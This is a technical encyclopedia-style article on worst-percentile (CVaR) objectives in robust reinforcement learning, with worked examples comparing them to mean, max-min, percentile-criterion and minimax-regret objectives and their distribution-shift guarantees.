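# Worst-percentile objectives in robust reinforcement learning

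## What is a worst-percentile objective?

A worst-percentile objective is a training goal in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Training normally aims to raise the program's average score over all the situations it might meet. With a worst-percentile objective, the aim is to raise the average over only the worst-scoring fraction ε (epsilon) of those situations, so ε = 0.1 means the worst 10%. Risk researchers call this average conditional value at risk (CVaR) and usually write the fraction as α. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016), named after its algorithm, brought the objective into deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks. The goal was to train policies in a simulator that would still work on a robot whose physical properties the simulator gets slightly wrong.

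### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and the world it acts on is called the environment. At every time step the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that maps each observation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and the agent learns by adjusting the network's weights, usually written θ. After each action the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going.

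A run is one instance of this exchange from start to finish. It is also called a trajectory, episode or rollout, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, treats these terms as interchangeable. The return of a run is the total of its rewards. This total is often discounted, so that a reward arriving t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Both the policy and the environment can be random, so the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. The usual goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the mean over all possible runs.

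A simulated hopping robot is one example. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation of a standard version, describes a flat, one-legged robot with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot. Each action consists of three torques, one for each hinge between these parts. At each step the reward is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The run ends when the robot sinks below a height of 0.7 or its torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, and otherwise after 1000 steps. Falling has no separate penalty, but it lowers the return because the robot misses the rewards from the remaining steps. A robot that stood still for a whole run would have a return of about 1000. Rajeswaran and colleagues, whose reward was nearly identical, took a return above 2500 as a rough sign that the robot had moved forward for the whole run without falling.

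### A family of environments

Suppose an engineer wants to train a policy for the hopper in simulation and then use it on a physical machine. The simulator needs values for the torso's mass and the ground's friction, and the engineer knows neither exactly. A single best guess is a poor basis for training. When Rajeswaran and colleagues trained separate policies at torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, each policy made the hopper fall over at masses only slightly different from the one it was trained on.

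The alternative is to train on a family of environments. The environments have the same states and actions, so a single policy can act in any of them. They differ in their parameters p, which are quantities such as mass and friction that stay fixed during a run and determine how the state changes in response to an action. The parameters may also affect the rewards and the starting state. Such families are not limited to robots. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of driving tasks that differ in weather and traffic density, and *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a video game that generates a new level for every episode.

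Training environments come from a source distribution, which is a probability distribution over p. For the hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues gave the torso mass a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, within limits of 3 and 9, and ground friction a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, within limits of 1.5 and 2.5. They also varied the damping and inertia of the joints. The source distribution represents the engineer's beliefs about the target environment, where the policy will have to work and whose p is unknown during training. Ideally the target is a member of the family, but a physical machine is likely to have some property that no setting of the simulator reproduces.

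The policy does not receive p as an input either, so it cannot use the torso's mass directly to select a gait. It has to control both heavy and light torsos using only its observations.

Domain randomisation means training on environments that the simulator draws at random from the source distribution. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara used it to train a controller that damps vibrations in a car's powertrain. Each training episode began with a fresh draw of two masses, three damping coefficients and the amount of play in the gears, each within 50% of its nominal value, and kept those values until it ended. Earlier methods instead fixed their sample of environments at the outset, according to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR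 Synthesis* (2026). Domain randomisation is now routine in robotics. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a simulation framework of that name, calls it a critical part of the transfer from simulation to reality and lists friction, gravity and mass among the quantities to vary. The monograph *Physical AI* (2026) recommends redrawing each quantity on the timescale at which it really changes, so that an object's mass stays the same for a whole episode while sensor noise changes with every reading. Quantities that change within an episode, such as sensor noise, therefore do not belong in p.

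Domain randomisation determines where the training environments come from, but not how to combine a policy's returns across them into one score. The standard choice, both in *Physical AI* and in the work of Yonezawa and colleagues, is the mean over the source distribution. A worst-percentile objective replaces this mean, which is called the risk-neutral objective.

### The objective

Write J(θ, p) for the expected return of the policy with weights θ in the environment with parameters p. To compute the worst-percentile objective, rank the environments by J(θ, p), start from the bottom, and keep going until the environments collected so far have a total probability of ε. The mean return over this collection is the policy's score, and training looks for the θ that makes it as high as possible. As a formula,

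$$J_\varepsilon(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\big[\, J(\theta,p) \;\big|\; J(\theta,p) \le q_\varepsilon(\theta) \,\big]$$

where P is the source distribution and q_ε(θ) is the quantile, the return below which a fraction ε of the environments falls. If several environments tie exactly at the quantile, only as many of them count as it takes to fill the fraction. Rajeswaran and colleagues write the objective as an integral over the worst environments without dividing by ε. That changes every score by the same constant factor, and so the best policy remains the same. Some methods rank single runs where this formula ranks environments.

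When ε = 1, the collection includes every environment and the score is the ordinary mean. As ε shrinks towards 0, only the worst environments remain and the score approaches the minimum. Maximising the minimum is the max-min objective, a traditional goal in robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for imperfectly known machines. Greenberg and colleagues present the worst-fraction mean as a generalisation of both the mean and the minimum.

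The environments in the worst fraction are called the tail environments. This set changes as the policy learns, since a policy that has learned to handle heavy torsos may then do worst with light ones.

A worst-percentile score is more sensitive to the source distribution than the mean is. *Physical AI* warns that overly broad ranges produce cautious policies without fixing the failures that occur in use. Suppose the policy does worst in a corner of the distribution that no real robot occupies, perhaps a very heavy torso on very slippery ground, and that this corner holds 5% of the probability. Its weight is 5% in the ordinary mean but one half in the worst-10% mean. An engineer who uses a small ε therefore has more reason to worry about whether the extremes of the source distribution are realistic.

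### A worked example

Suppose there are ten equally likely environments and three candidate policies. Policy A earns a return of 100 in nine environments and 0 in the other, as a fast gait might if it failed completely on the most slippery floor. Policy B earns 80 in nine environments and 70 in one. Policy C, the most cautious, earns 72 in all ten.

The mean is (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90 for A, (9 × 80 + 70) / 10 = 79 for B, and 72 for C, so an engineer who maximises the mean will choose A. The minima are 0, 70 and 72 respectively, so one who maximises the minimum will choose C.

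Now let ε = 0.2, so that the score is the average return over the worst two of the ten environments. A's two lowest returns are 0 and 100, so its score is (0 + 100) / 2 = 50. B scores (70 + 80) / 2 = 75, and C again scores 72. B is now the best choice, although it has neither the highest mean nor the highest minimum.

| Policy | Minimum (ε = 0.1 or less) | Worst 20% (ε = 0.2) | Worst half (ε = 0.5) | Mean (ε = 1) |
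|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 78 | 79 |
| C | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Best policy | C | B | A | A |

We can calculate exactly where the preference changes. When ε is at least 0.1, the tail consists of the single bad environment, with weight 0.1, and good environments, with the remaining weight ε − 0.1. Policy A therefore scores 100 × (ε − 0.1) / ε = 100 − 10/ε. Similarly, policy B scores 80 − 1/ε, while policy C always scores 72. B and C tie at ε = 0.125, where the tail consists of the worst environment and a quarter of the next. A and B tie at ε = 0.45. C is therefore best below 0.125, B between 0.125 and 0.45, and A above 0.45.

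At ε = 0.5, the objective excludes the better half of the environments, but the policy that fails completely in one environment out of ten still scores highest. The failure makes up only a fifth of the tail, and the four returns of 100 in the rest of the tail outweigh it. An ε below 1 is therefore not always enough to rule out a policy that fails disastrously in some environments. How small ε must be depends on how common those environments are and on how much return the other policies lose elsewhere.

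### What "percentile" means here

A worst-percentile objective is the average return over the environments whose returns fall below a chosen percentile. The percentile only sets the cut-off, though the name can suggest that it is the quantity being optimized. Rajeswaran and colleagues use the phrase "worst ε-percentile of MDPs", where an MDP (Markov decision process) is the mathematical description of one environment.

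Another objective, described in almost the same words, maximises the percentile itself. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) study this "percentile criterion" in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and describe it as maximising returns for the worst α-percentile model. A policy's score is the largest number y such that its expected return is at least y with probability 1 − α. This number is a quantile, known in finance as value at risk.

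The two objectives can rank policies very differently, as the ten environments show. With α = 0.2, the percentile criterion scores a policy by the highest return it reaches in at least 80% of the environments. Policy A reaches 100 in 90% of them, so it scores 100, against 80 for B and 72 for C. A therefore ranks first, whereas it ranked last under the worst-20% mean. The percentile also doesn't depend on how badly A fails, because it only marks where the tail begins. If A's return in the bad environment were −1000 instead of 0, its percentile score would still be 100, but its worst-20% mean would drop from 50 to −450.

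The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats both objectives as sets of weights over percentiles. The percentile criterion puts all the weight on one percentile, while the CVaR criterion, which is the worst-fraction mean, spreads it evenly over every percentile up to the cut-off. Optimising the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, meaning that no fast general method is known, and the survey gives this as a reason to consider other weightings.

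A single paper can use both quantities. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained their hopper on the mean of the worst 10% of returns (ε = 0.1), but they reported the 10th percentile of returns as a stand-in for worst-case performance.

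## Why not optimise the average, or the single worst case?

The mean and the minimum both have advantages that a worst-percentile objective partly gives up. Maximising the mean uses every training run, and it is the right choice when good results in some environments make up for bad results in others. For example, a company operating thousands of robots whose masses and frictions follow the source distribution gets the highest total return from the policy with the highest mean. Maximising the minimum requires only a range of possible environments, not a probability distribution over them, and its guarantee holds in every environment in that range.

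### Failures behind a high mean

Unlike the company, an engineer with a single robot has only one torso mass and one floor to deal with, so high returns at other masses don't help if the robot falls over at its own. Greenberg and colleagues argue that if 10% of clients report poor performance, others may stay away, however good the average is. Petrik's lecture slides *Safe RL* (2023) compare three policies for controlling pests on a farm. All three have an expected profit of $1,000 per season, but profits vary far more under two of them, and a failed crop can be catastrophic.

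Repairing a rare failure also raises the mean very little. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a policy is perfect except in a region with 1% of the probability, where it scores 0. Its mean is then 0.99. Training never reaches the exact maximum in practice, so it may well stop at such a policy.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a dangerous version of this problem. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can happen when the right and wrong goals call for the same behaviour in most training levels, and pursuing the wrong one lowers the return in only a few revealing levels. Suppose training may stop at any policy whose mean return is within δ of the best possible. If revealing levels make up at most δ of the training distribution,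 then some policy within that tolerance pursues the wrong goal everywhere. It loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each revealing level, so its mean return falls short by at most the revealing levels' share of the distribution.

The theorem establishes only that training could end with such a policy. To find out whether it does, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks in which a simulated mouse moves through a maze of 13 by 13 cells:

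- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. Ordinary levels have the cheese in the top-left corner, and revealing levels have it anywhere.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the reward is again for the cheese, which lies on a dish in ordinary levels and usually apart from it in revealing ones.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns rewards for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. Revealing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that gathers every key wastes time.

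They used domain randomisation to train policies for mean return, varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and tested the policies on revealing levels alone. In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, the policies pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. Below these thresholds, the policies still did well in ordinary levels, and in revealing levels they went efficiently to the corner or the dish. This shows that they had learned to navigate but had not learned the right goal.

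Longer training helped only a little. Each round used 256 mazes in parallel, so a share of 0.1% means about one revealing maze every four rounds. At that share, training beyond the standard 200 million steps gradually corrected policies in Cheese on a Dish. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps left them well short of what most of the regret-based methods described below achieved in 200 million.

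How rare revealing levels can be before they stop influencing training depends on how conspicuous the wrong goal is. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's observations represented the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the dish appeared only once, training for the mean was fairly robust even with few revealing levels. Earlier researchers had also found that 2% revealing levels was enough in a different game, CoinRun.

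A worst-percentile objective should help here because it multiplies the weight of a bad region by up to 1/ε. If a share r of levels are revealing, the wrong-goal policy loses at most r in the mean but up to r/ε in the mean over the worst fraction ε. The theorem's condition r ≤ δ then becomes r ≤ εδ, so with ε = 0.1 the revealing levels would have to be ten times rarer for the same argument to apply. This is only a calculation, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and regret but did not train on a worst fraction.

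### Robust Markov decision processes

The max-min objective entered reinforcement learning from robust control through work on robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process includes the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In practice these probabilities have to be estimated from data, and small errors in them can make the computed policy perform much worse than expected. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* and Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) both start from this problem.

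Their solution was to replace each estimate with a set of plausible values and to judge a policy by its lowest expected return over the whole set:

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{p \in U} \; J(\theta,p)$$

Here U is the set of environments under consideration, called the uncertainty set. Iyengar interprets the problem as a game, in which a decision maker chooses a policy and an adversary, having seen it, chooses the transition probabilities that hurt it most. Given one further assumption, this game has a convenient solution. Let V(s) be the best return that a policy can guarantee from state s, and let U(s,a) be the set of plausible distributions over the next state s′ after action a. Then

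$$V(s) \;=\; \max_a \; \min_{q \in U(s,a)} \; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim q}\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

Without the minimum, this is the standard equation for solving a Markov decision process by working backwards from later states to earlier ones. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that, for well-chosen sets, taking the minimum increases the computation by only a logarithmic factor.

The further assumption, called rectangularity, is that the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for any others. With a hopping robot, the adversary could then make the torso heavy during take-off and light during landing, although a real torso has only one mass. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) describes the resulting policies as very conservative by design, particularly when the uncertainty set is large. Requiring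 the adversary to keep one set of physical properties for a whole run is more realistic but makes the problem harder to solve.

Even with that restriction, the max-min objective does not depend on how likely each environment is. An environment in U with a probability of one in a million can determine the policy as easily as the most likely one. Nilim and El Ghaoui left probabilities out because the alternative they considered needs a complete prior distribution, which is difficult to supply. But setting the boundary of U still involves probabilities. Both papers build their sets from statistical confidence regions, as does *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010). Its region contains the true parameters with a pre-specified probability 1 − β, so the choice of β determines which environment is the worst one.

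In the hopper example, torso mass had a mean of 6 and an upper limit of 9, two standard deviations above the mean. If the engineer raises the limit to three standard deviations, the heaviest torso has a mass of 10.5. Assuming that heavier torsos are always harder to control, the max-min policy then has to be redesigned around that torso, even though the added masses hold only about 2% of the probability. A worst-percentile objective with ε = 0.1 would give them about a fifth of its weight.

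Max-min gives no guidance when the worst environment is hopeless. Greenberg and colleagues mention medical treatments in which some patients die whatever the doctor does, so the minimum return is the same for every policy. Even when the worst environment isn't hopeless, once a policy reaches the best possible return there, exceeding that return elsewhere doesn't improve its max-min score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed this effect in mazes, where they trained policies against an adversary that selected the levels with the lowest returns. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable because walls separated the mouse from the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The policies failed even in the ordinary levels, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

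Deep reinforcement learning has its own max-min methods. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced RARL, which trains a second agent to disrupt the first. In the hopper task, this adversary applies a force to the foot at every step, and its reward is the negative of the hopper's. Training alternates between the two policies, holding one fixed while the other improves. The designer sets a limit on the force, which plays the role of ε. Raising the limit corresponds to lowering the percentile, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. If the limit is too high, the adversary can make the task impossible, so the problem of a hopeless worst case arises again. A limit on force also doesn't translate into a fraction of environments, so the designer can't choose it by deciding what share of cases should count. The advantage of RARL is that nobody has to list the parameters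 that might differ in the real world. Policies trained with it at a single mass and friction became more robust to changes in both.

### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed the percentile criterion as an early compromise between optimistic and pessimistic objectives. A policy's score, such as the return it reaches with 90% probability, is easy to explain to whoever must approve the policy. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) adds that if the guaranteed return is too low, that person can gather more data or choose another strategy before anything goes wrong. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that the criterion becomes ordinary robust optimisation at the highest confidence level (ε = 0).

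Computation was the main obstacle. Delage and Mannor found efficient solutions for some kinds of uncertainty and showed that others are highly intractable. Uncertainty about the rewards alone can make the problem NP-hard. They also found an approximation with an error that *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports as order 1/√(εN), where N is the number of observed transitions for the least-explored state-action pair. Halving ε therefore requires about twice as much data for the same bound. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010), published the same year, proposes another compromise. It uses a series of nested uncertainty sets, each with its own confidence level, so it doesn't need a single cut-off.

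A worst-percentile objective takes into account how badly a policy fails below the cut-off, which the percentile criterion ignores. This is an improvement when the failures are avoidable, but a handicap otherwise.

### Unsolvable environments in the tail

Suppose that 5% of environments are unsolvable, meaning that every policy gets the lowest possible return, 0. With ε = 0.05, these environments fill the tail. The worst-percentile objective is then no better than max-min, because both give every policy a score of 0, even one that is perfect in the other 95% of environments.

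With ε = 0.2, unsolvable environments make up a quarter of the tail. In general, if their share is u and u is less than ε, the score is

$$J_\varepsilon(\theta) \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon-u}{\varepsilon}\; M(\theta)$$

where M(θ) is the policy's mean return over the rest of the tail, all of which is solvable. The fraction in front is the same for every policy, so it lowers the scores without changing their order. The objective still ranks policies sensibly, but it ranks them by a smaller fraction of the solvable environments than the engineer chose.

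| ε | Share of the tail that is unsolvable | Share of solvable environments that count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 15.8% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 47.4% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Unsolvable cases also waste training runs. At ε = 0.2, a quarter of the runs in the tail contain nothing to learn from, and an engineer who doesn't know u cannot tell how much of the tail is useful. In Cheese in the Corner, where about 18% of the ordinary levels were unsolvable, every policy would have scored 0 on a worst-10% objective, and the tenfold gain calculated earlier would have disappeared. In a maze, the designer can find the unsolvable levels with a shortest-path algorithm and remove them, but there is rarely a comparable test for a robot.

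The percentile criterion handles this case better. With ε = 0.1, the unsolvable 5% lies below the cut-off and does not affect the score. However, a policy can also fail completely in another 5% of environments that it could have solved, without lowering its score.

Any objective that compares raw returns does not distinguish a hard environment from one the policy handles badly. Suppose the best possible hopper gets a return of 800 on a very slippery floor and 3,000 on other floors. Once the policy reaches 800 on the slippery floor, it can't improve there, but that floor stays in the tail and keeps taking up weight. Meanwhile, the policy might get only 1,500 on an ordinary floor, half of what is possible, and that floor would still be left out of the tail.

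### Minimax regret

The main rival answer is to measure a policy in each environment against the best that any policy could do there. The difference is called regret:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\theta,p) \;=\; \max_{\theta'} J(\theta',p) \;-\; J(\theta,p)$$

Under the minimax regret objective, the best policy is the one whose largest regret is smallest. In the hopper example, the regret is 0 on the slippery floor and 1,500 on the ordinary one, so training concentrates on the ordinary floor. Unsolvable environments always have zero regret, so they don't influence training, and the designer doesn't have to identify them.

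Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that minimax regret also prevents goal misgeneralisation in principle. If a policy's largest regret is within δ of the smallest achievable, its mean return is within δ of the best possible on any distribution over the same levels, however rare the levels that reveal a wrong goal were in training. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. A policy that has to infer the torso's mass from its observations has a weaker guarantee.

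In the experiments, the regret-based methods stored 4,096 levels in which the current policy had high estimated regret, and trained on those. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were revealing, whereas training for the mean needed 10%. The most flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. Given exact regrets, it was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

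Exact regrets are rarely available, because they depend on the best achievable return in each level. A common substitute for that return is the highest return any training run has reached in the level. With this substitute, a solvable level that the agent has never solved looks the same as an unsolvable one. In Keys and Chests, where high returns in revealing levels seldom occur by chance, ACCEL with estimated regrets did worse than plain domain randomisation.

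Minimax regret also shares two weaknesses with max-min. It depends on a single extreme environment regardless of its probability, and therefore on where the designer set the limits of the environment family. Averaging regret over the worst fraction ε would take probability into account, but would still require an estimate of the best achievable return.

Minimax regret has a further weakness when no policy can do well everywhere at once. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is turn at random, for an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1 in each maze. In the other, ordinary mazes, reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing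 earns 0, so regret can never exceed 0.9. A policy that turns at random in the T-mazes therefore satisfies the minimax regret objective even if it fails every ordinary maze. An adversary that maximises regret will choose the T-mazes every time, so the agent may never see the ordinary mazes it could learn to solve, even though it has nothing more to learn from the T-mazes.

A worst-percentile objective is less vulnerable to this trap because the T-mazes' share of the tail is limited by their probability. If they make up 1% of all levels, they fill at most 5% of the tail at ε = 0.2, and ordinary mazes fill the rest.

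Beukman and colleagues propose a fix that keeps regret as the objective. Once training has reached the regret bound, their algorithm, ReMiDi, freezes the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary has chosen. It then minimises the largest regret over the remaining levels without changing that behaviour, and repeats. Each round preserves the original guarantee, and the largest regret among the remaining levels never rises. In tests with a lot of unavoidable regret, ReMiDi kept learning after standard regret-based training had stalled. The full procedure ends only when the adversary has sampled every level, which is infeasible, so a practical version has to stop earlier.

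## How does the objective relate to conditional value at risk?

The worst-percentile objective is conditional value at risk applied to returns, so the mathematics developed for financial portfolios also applies to it. The objective has three equivalent forms, one of which gives a precise guarantee about a policy's performance when the target environments are distributed differently from the training ones.

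### Definitions for returns

Let R be a random return, either J(θ, p) for an environment drawn from the source distribution or the return of a single run. The value at risk at level ε is the quantile:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(R) \;=\; \min\{\, z : P(R \le z) \ge \varepsilon \,\}$$

Sometimes a whole range of values could serve as the quantile. Policy A from the worked example earns 0 in one environment out of ten and 100 in the rest, so at ε = 0.1 any number from 0 to 100 separates the worst tenth from the others. The formula above picks 0, while Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use a definition that picks 100. The choice makes no difference to CVaR, which is the average of the quantiles at all levels up to ε:

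$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R) \;=\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon} \mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du$$

For policy A at ε = 0.2, the quantile is 0 for the first half of the range and 100 for the second half, so the average is 50, as before.

Finance papers usually measure losses, so higher values are worse, and they state the level as a confidence level, 1 − ε. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) lists 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the common choices, which correspond to ε = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Many papers call conditional value at risk "expected shortfall".

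CVaR is the average of the quantiles up to level ε. Quantiles rise with the level u, so this average is never higher than the quantile at ε, which is VaR. At least a fraction 1 − ε of environments therefore give a return no lower than the CVaR score. As ε increases, higher quantiles enter the average gradually, so the score rises without jumps. VaR can jump, as policy A's does from 0 to 100 when ε passes 0.1.

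### Ties at the quantile

CVaR is the mean of the outcomes at or below the quantile when the distribution is continuous, but this shorthand can be badly wrong when many outcomes tie. Policy A's quantile at ε = 0.2 is 100, and all ten environments have returns of 100 or less, so the shorthand gives the ordinary mean. Averaging only the outcomes strictly below the quantile is also wrong, because it includes only the one failure.

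| Policy (ε = 0.2) | Mean at or below the quantile | Mean strictly below it | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 79 | 70 | 75 |
| C | 72 | undefined | 72 |

An engineer who used the "at or below" version would choose A, the policy that CVaR ranks last.

The definition given earlier avoids both errors by counting only part of the tied group. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, illustrate this with six equally likely scenarios and a tail of 5/12. The two worst scenarios fill 4/12 and half of the next fills the remainder, so their weights in the average are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. For returns, with q as the quantile, the general rule is

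$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R) \;=\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big( \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\mathbf{1}\{R<q\}\big] + \big(\varepsilon - P(R<q)\big)\,q \Big)$$

where the indicator 1{R<q} is 1 for outcomes below q and 0 otherwise. For A this is (0 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.2 = 50.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's original paper assumed no ties, and their follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, removed the assumption. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) compared several definitions then in use and found that most agree for continuous distributions, but that some lose a property called coherence, explained below, when the distribution has jumps. Ties are common in reinforcement learning, since every failed maze run may return exactly 0. Even without ties, computing the tail of a finite sample requires splitting an outcome whenever ε times the sample size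 isn't a whole number. With 15 runs and ε = 0.1, the tail is the worst run plus half of the next.

### Rockafellar and Uryasev's form

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way to compute CVaR without knowing the quantile first. In terms of returns, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R) \;=\; \max_{y}\;\Big\{\, y - \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-R)^+\big] \Big\}$$

where (y − R)⁺ is the shortfall of R below y, or 0 if R is at least y. To see why this works, raise y by a small amount. The first term grows by that amount, and the second grows by the same amount multiplied by P(R < y)/ε. Raising y therefore pays as long as less than a fraction ε of outcomes lies below it. The gain stops at the quantile, where the expression equals CVaR.

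For policy A at ε = 0.2, the expression is y − 5 × 0.1 × y = 0.5y when y is between 0 and 100. When y is above 100, the returns in the other nine environments are also below y, and the expression becomes 450 − 4y. The maximum is 50, at y = 100.

This form is useful for optimisation because the policy and y can be adjusted together, without sorting outcomes to find the cut-off at every step. In finance, if losses are a convex function of the portfolio, the combined problem is also convex, so any local optimum is a global one. With linear losses and a finite sample of scenarios, the problem reduces to a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Deep reinforcement learning can use the same formula, but a neural network's return is not a concave function of its weights, so the optimisation is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

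For a fixed y, the form also turns a risk-averse problem into an ordinary expected-reward problem. If R is the return of a single run, maximising the expression means minimising the expected shortfall below y, which is equivalent to giving the agent a single reward of −(y − R)⁺ at the end of the run. The agent must track the reward it has collected so far, because the best action may depend on whether it has already reached y. Luo and Delage point out the drawback that the agent receives no feedback on its performance until the run is over.

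### The worst reweighting

CVaR is also the lowest mean that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if it may multiply each probability by at most 1/ε:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(R) \;=\; \min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}[\,w R\,] \qquad \text{subject to } 0 \le w \le \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}, \quad \mathbb{E}[w]=1$$

Here w is the factor applied to each outcome's probability, and the condition E[w] = 1 makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Mathematicians call this the dual form. The adversary does best by giving the worst outcome as much probability as the limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the total reaches 1.

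In the worked example, each environment has a probability of 0.1, and at ε = 0.2 the adversary may multiply it by up to 5. Against policy A, the adversary raises the probability of the bad environment to 0.5 and has to put the other 0.5 on environments where A earns 100, so the mean is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. Against B, the same approach gives a mean of 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 80 = 75. C's mean stays at 72 because it earns 72 in every environment. These means match the worst-20% scores in the earlier table.

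Some training methods use the dual form directly. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) trained a diffusion model to generate whole synthetic runs, steered it towards runs with low returns, and trained the policy on the results. The steering weights each run by a factor that falls smoothly as the return rises, which only approximates the sharp cut-off of the exact solution. The policies outperformed those from existing robust methods on simulated robots with altered physics.

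### What a score guarantees

In the dual form, w can be read as the ratio of an environment's frequency in deployment to its frequency in training. If this ratio is at most 1/ε for every environment, the deployment mix is one the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's mean return in deployment is at least its CVaR score.

Suppose a manufacturer trains with slippery floors in 10% of environments, but half its customers have them. This fivefold increase is the largest the guarantee covers at ε = 0.2. If the slippery floor is the bad environment for both policies, B's mean return falls to 75 and A's to 50, which equal their scores. If 80% of customers have slippery floors, the increase is eightfold and the guarantee no longer applies. B's mean return is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 = 72, below its score of 75.

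The engineer can therefore also choose ε by estimating how wrong the source distribution might be. An ε of 0.1 protects against probabilities that are too low by a factor of up to ten. The objective differs from max-min in that it protects against a given set of mixes of environments rather than a set of individual environments.

The difference matters to an engineer with one robot. A single target environment amounts to a mix that puts all its probability on that environment. With ten equally likely source environments, this multiplies the target's probability by ten, so only an ε of 0.1 or less covers it, and at that level CVaR is the minimum. With a continuous source distribution, no positive ε covers it. Even without that coverage, if the robot really is a random draw from the source distribution, its return will be at least the score with probability 1 − ε or more.

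The guarantee does not cover environments with zero training probability, because multiplying zero by 1/ε still gives zero. Godbout and Durand (2025) note this property of the reweighting in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. The hopper's source distribution stopped at a torso mass of 9, so no choice of ε extends the guarantee to a torso mass of 9.5. The guarantee also excludes any physical effect that the simulator leaves out.

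### Errors in the model of a run

A similar guarantee applies within a single environment whose transition probabilities the engineer has got wrong. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, considered an adversary that multiplies the probability of each transition in a run by some factor. The factors may differ from step to step, but their product along any run must not exceed a budget η. They showed that the worst expected return under this budget equals the CVaR of the run's return at ε = 1/η. (They worked with costs, so in their version the adversary maximises.)

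The proof uses whole runs as the outcomes in the dual form. The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, so multiplying each transition probability by a factor multiplies the run's probability by the product of those factors. That product is at most η, and the new run probabilities still add up to 1, so the product meets the conditions on w.

Chow and colleagues write each factor as a function of only the current and next states. The equality holds in general only if the state includes the history of the run, because whether a run ends up in the tail depends on rewards already collected.

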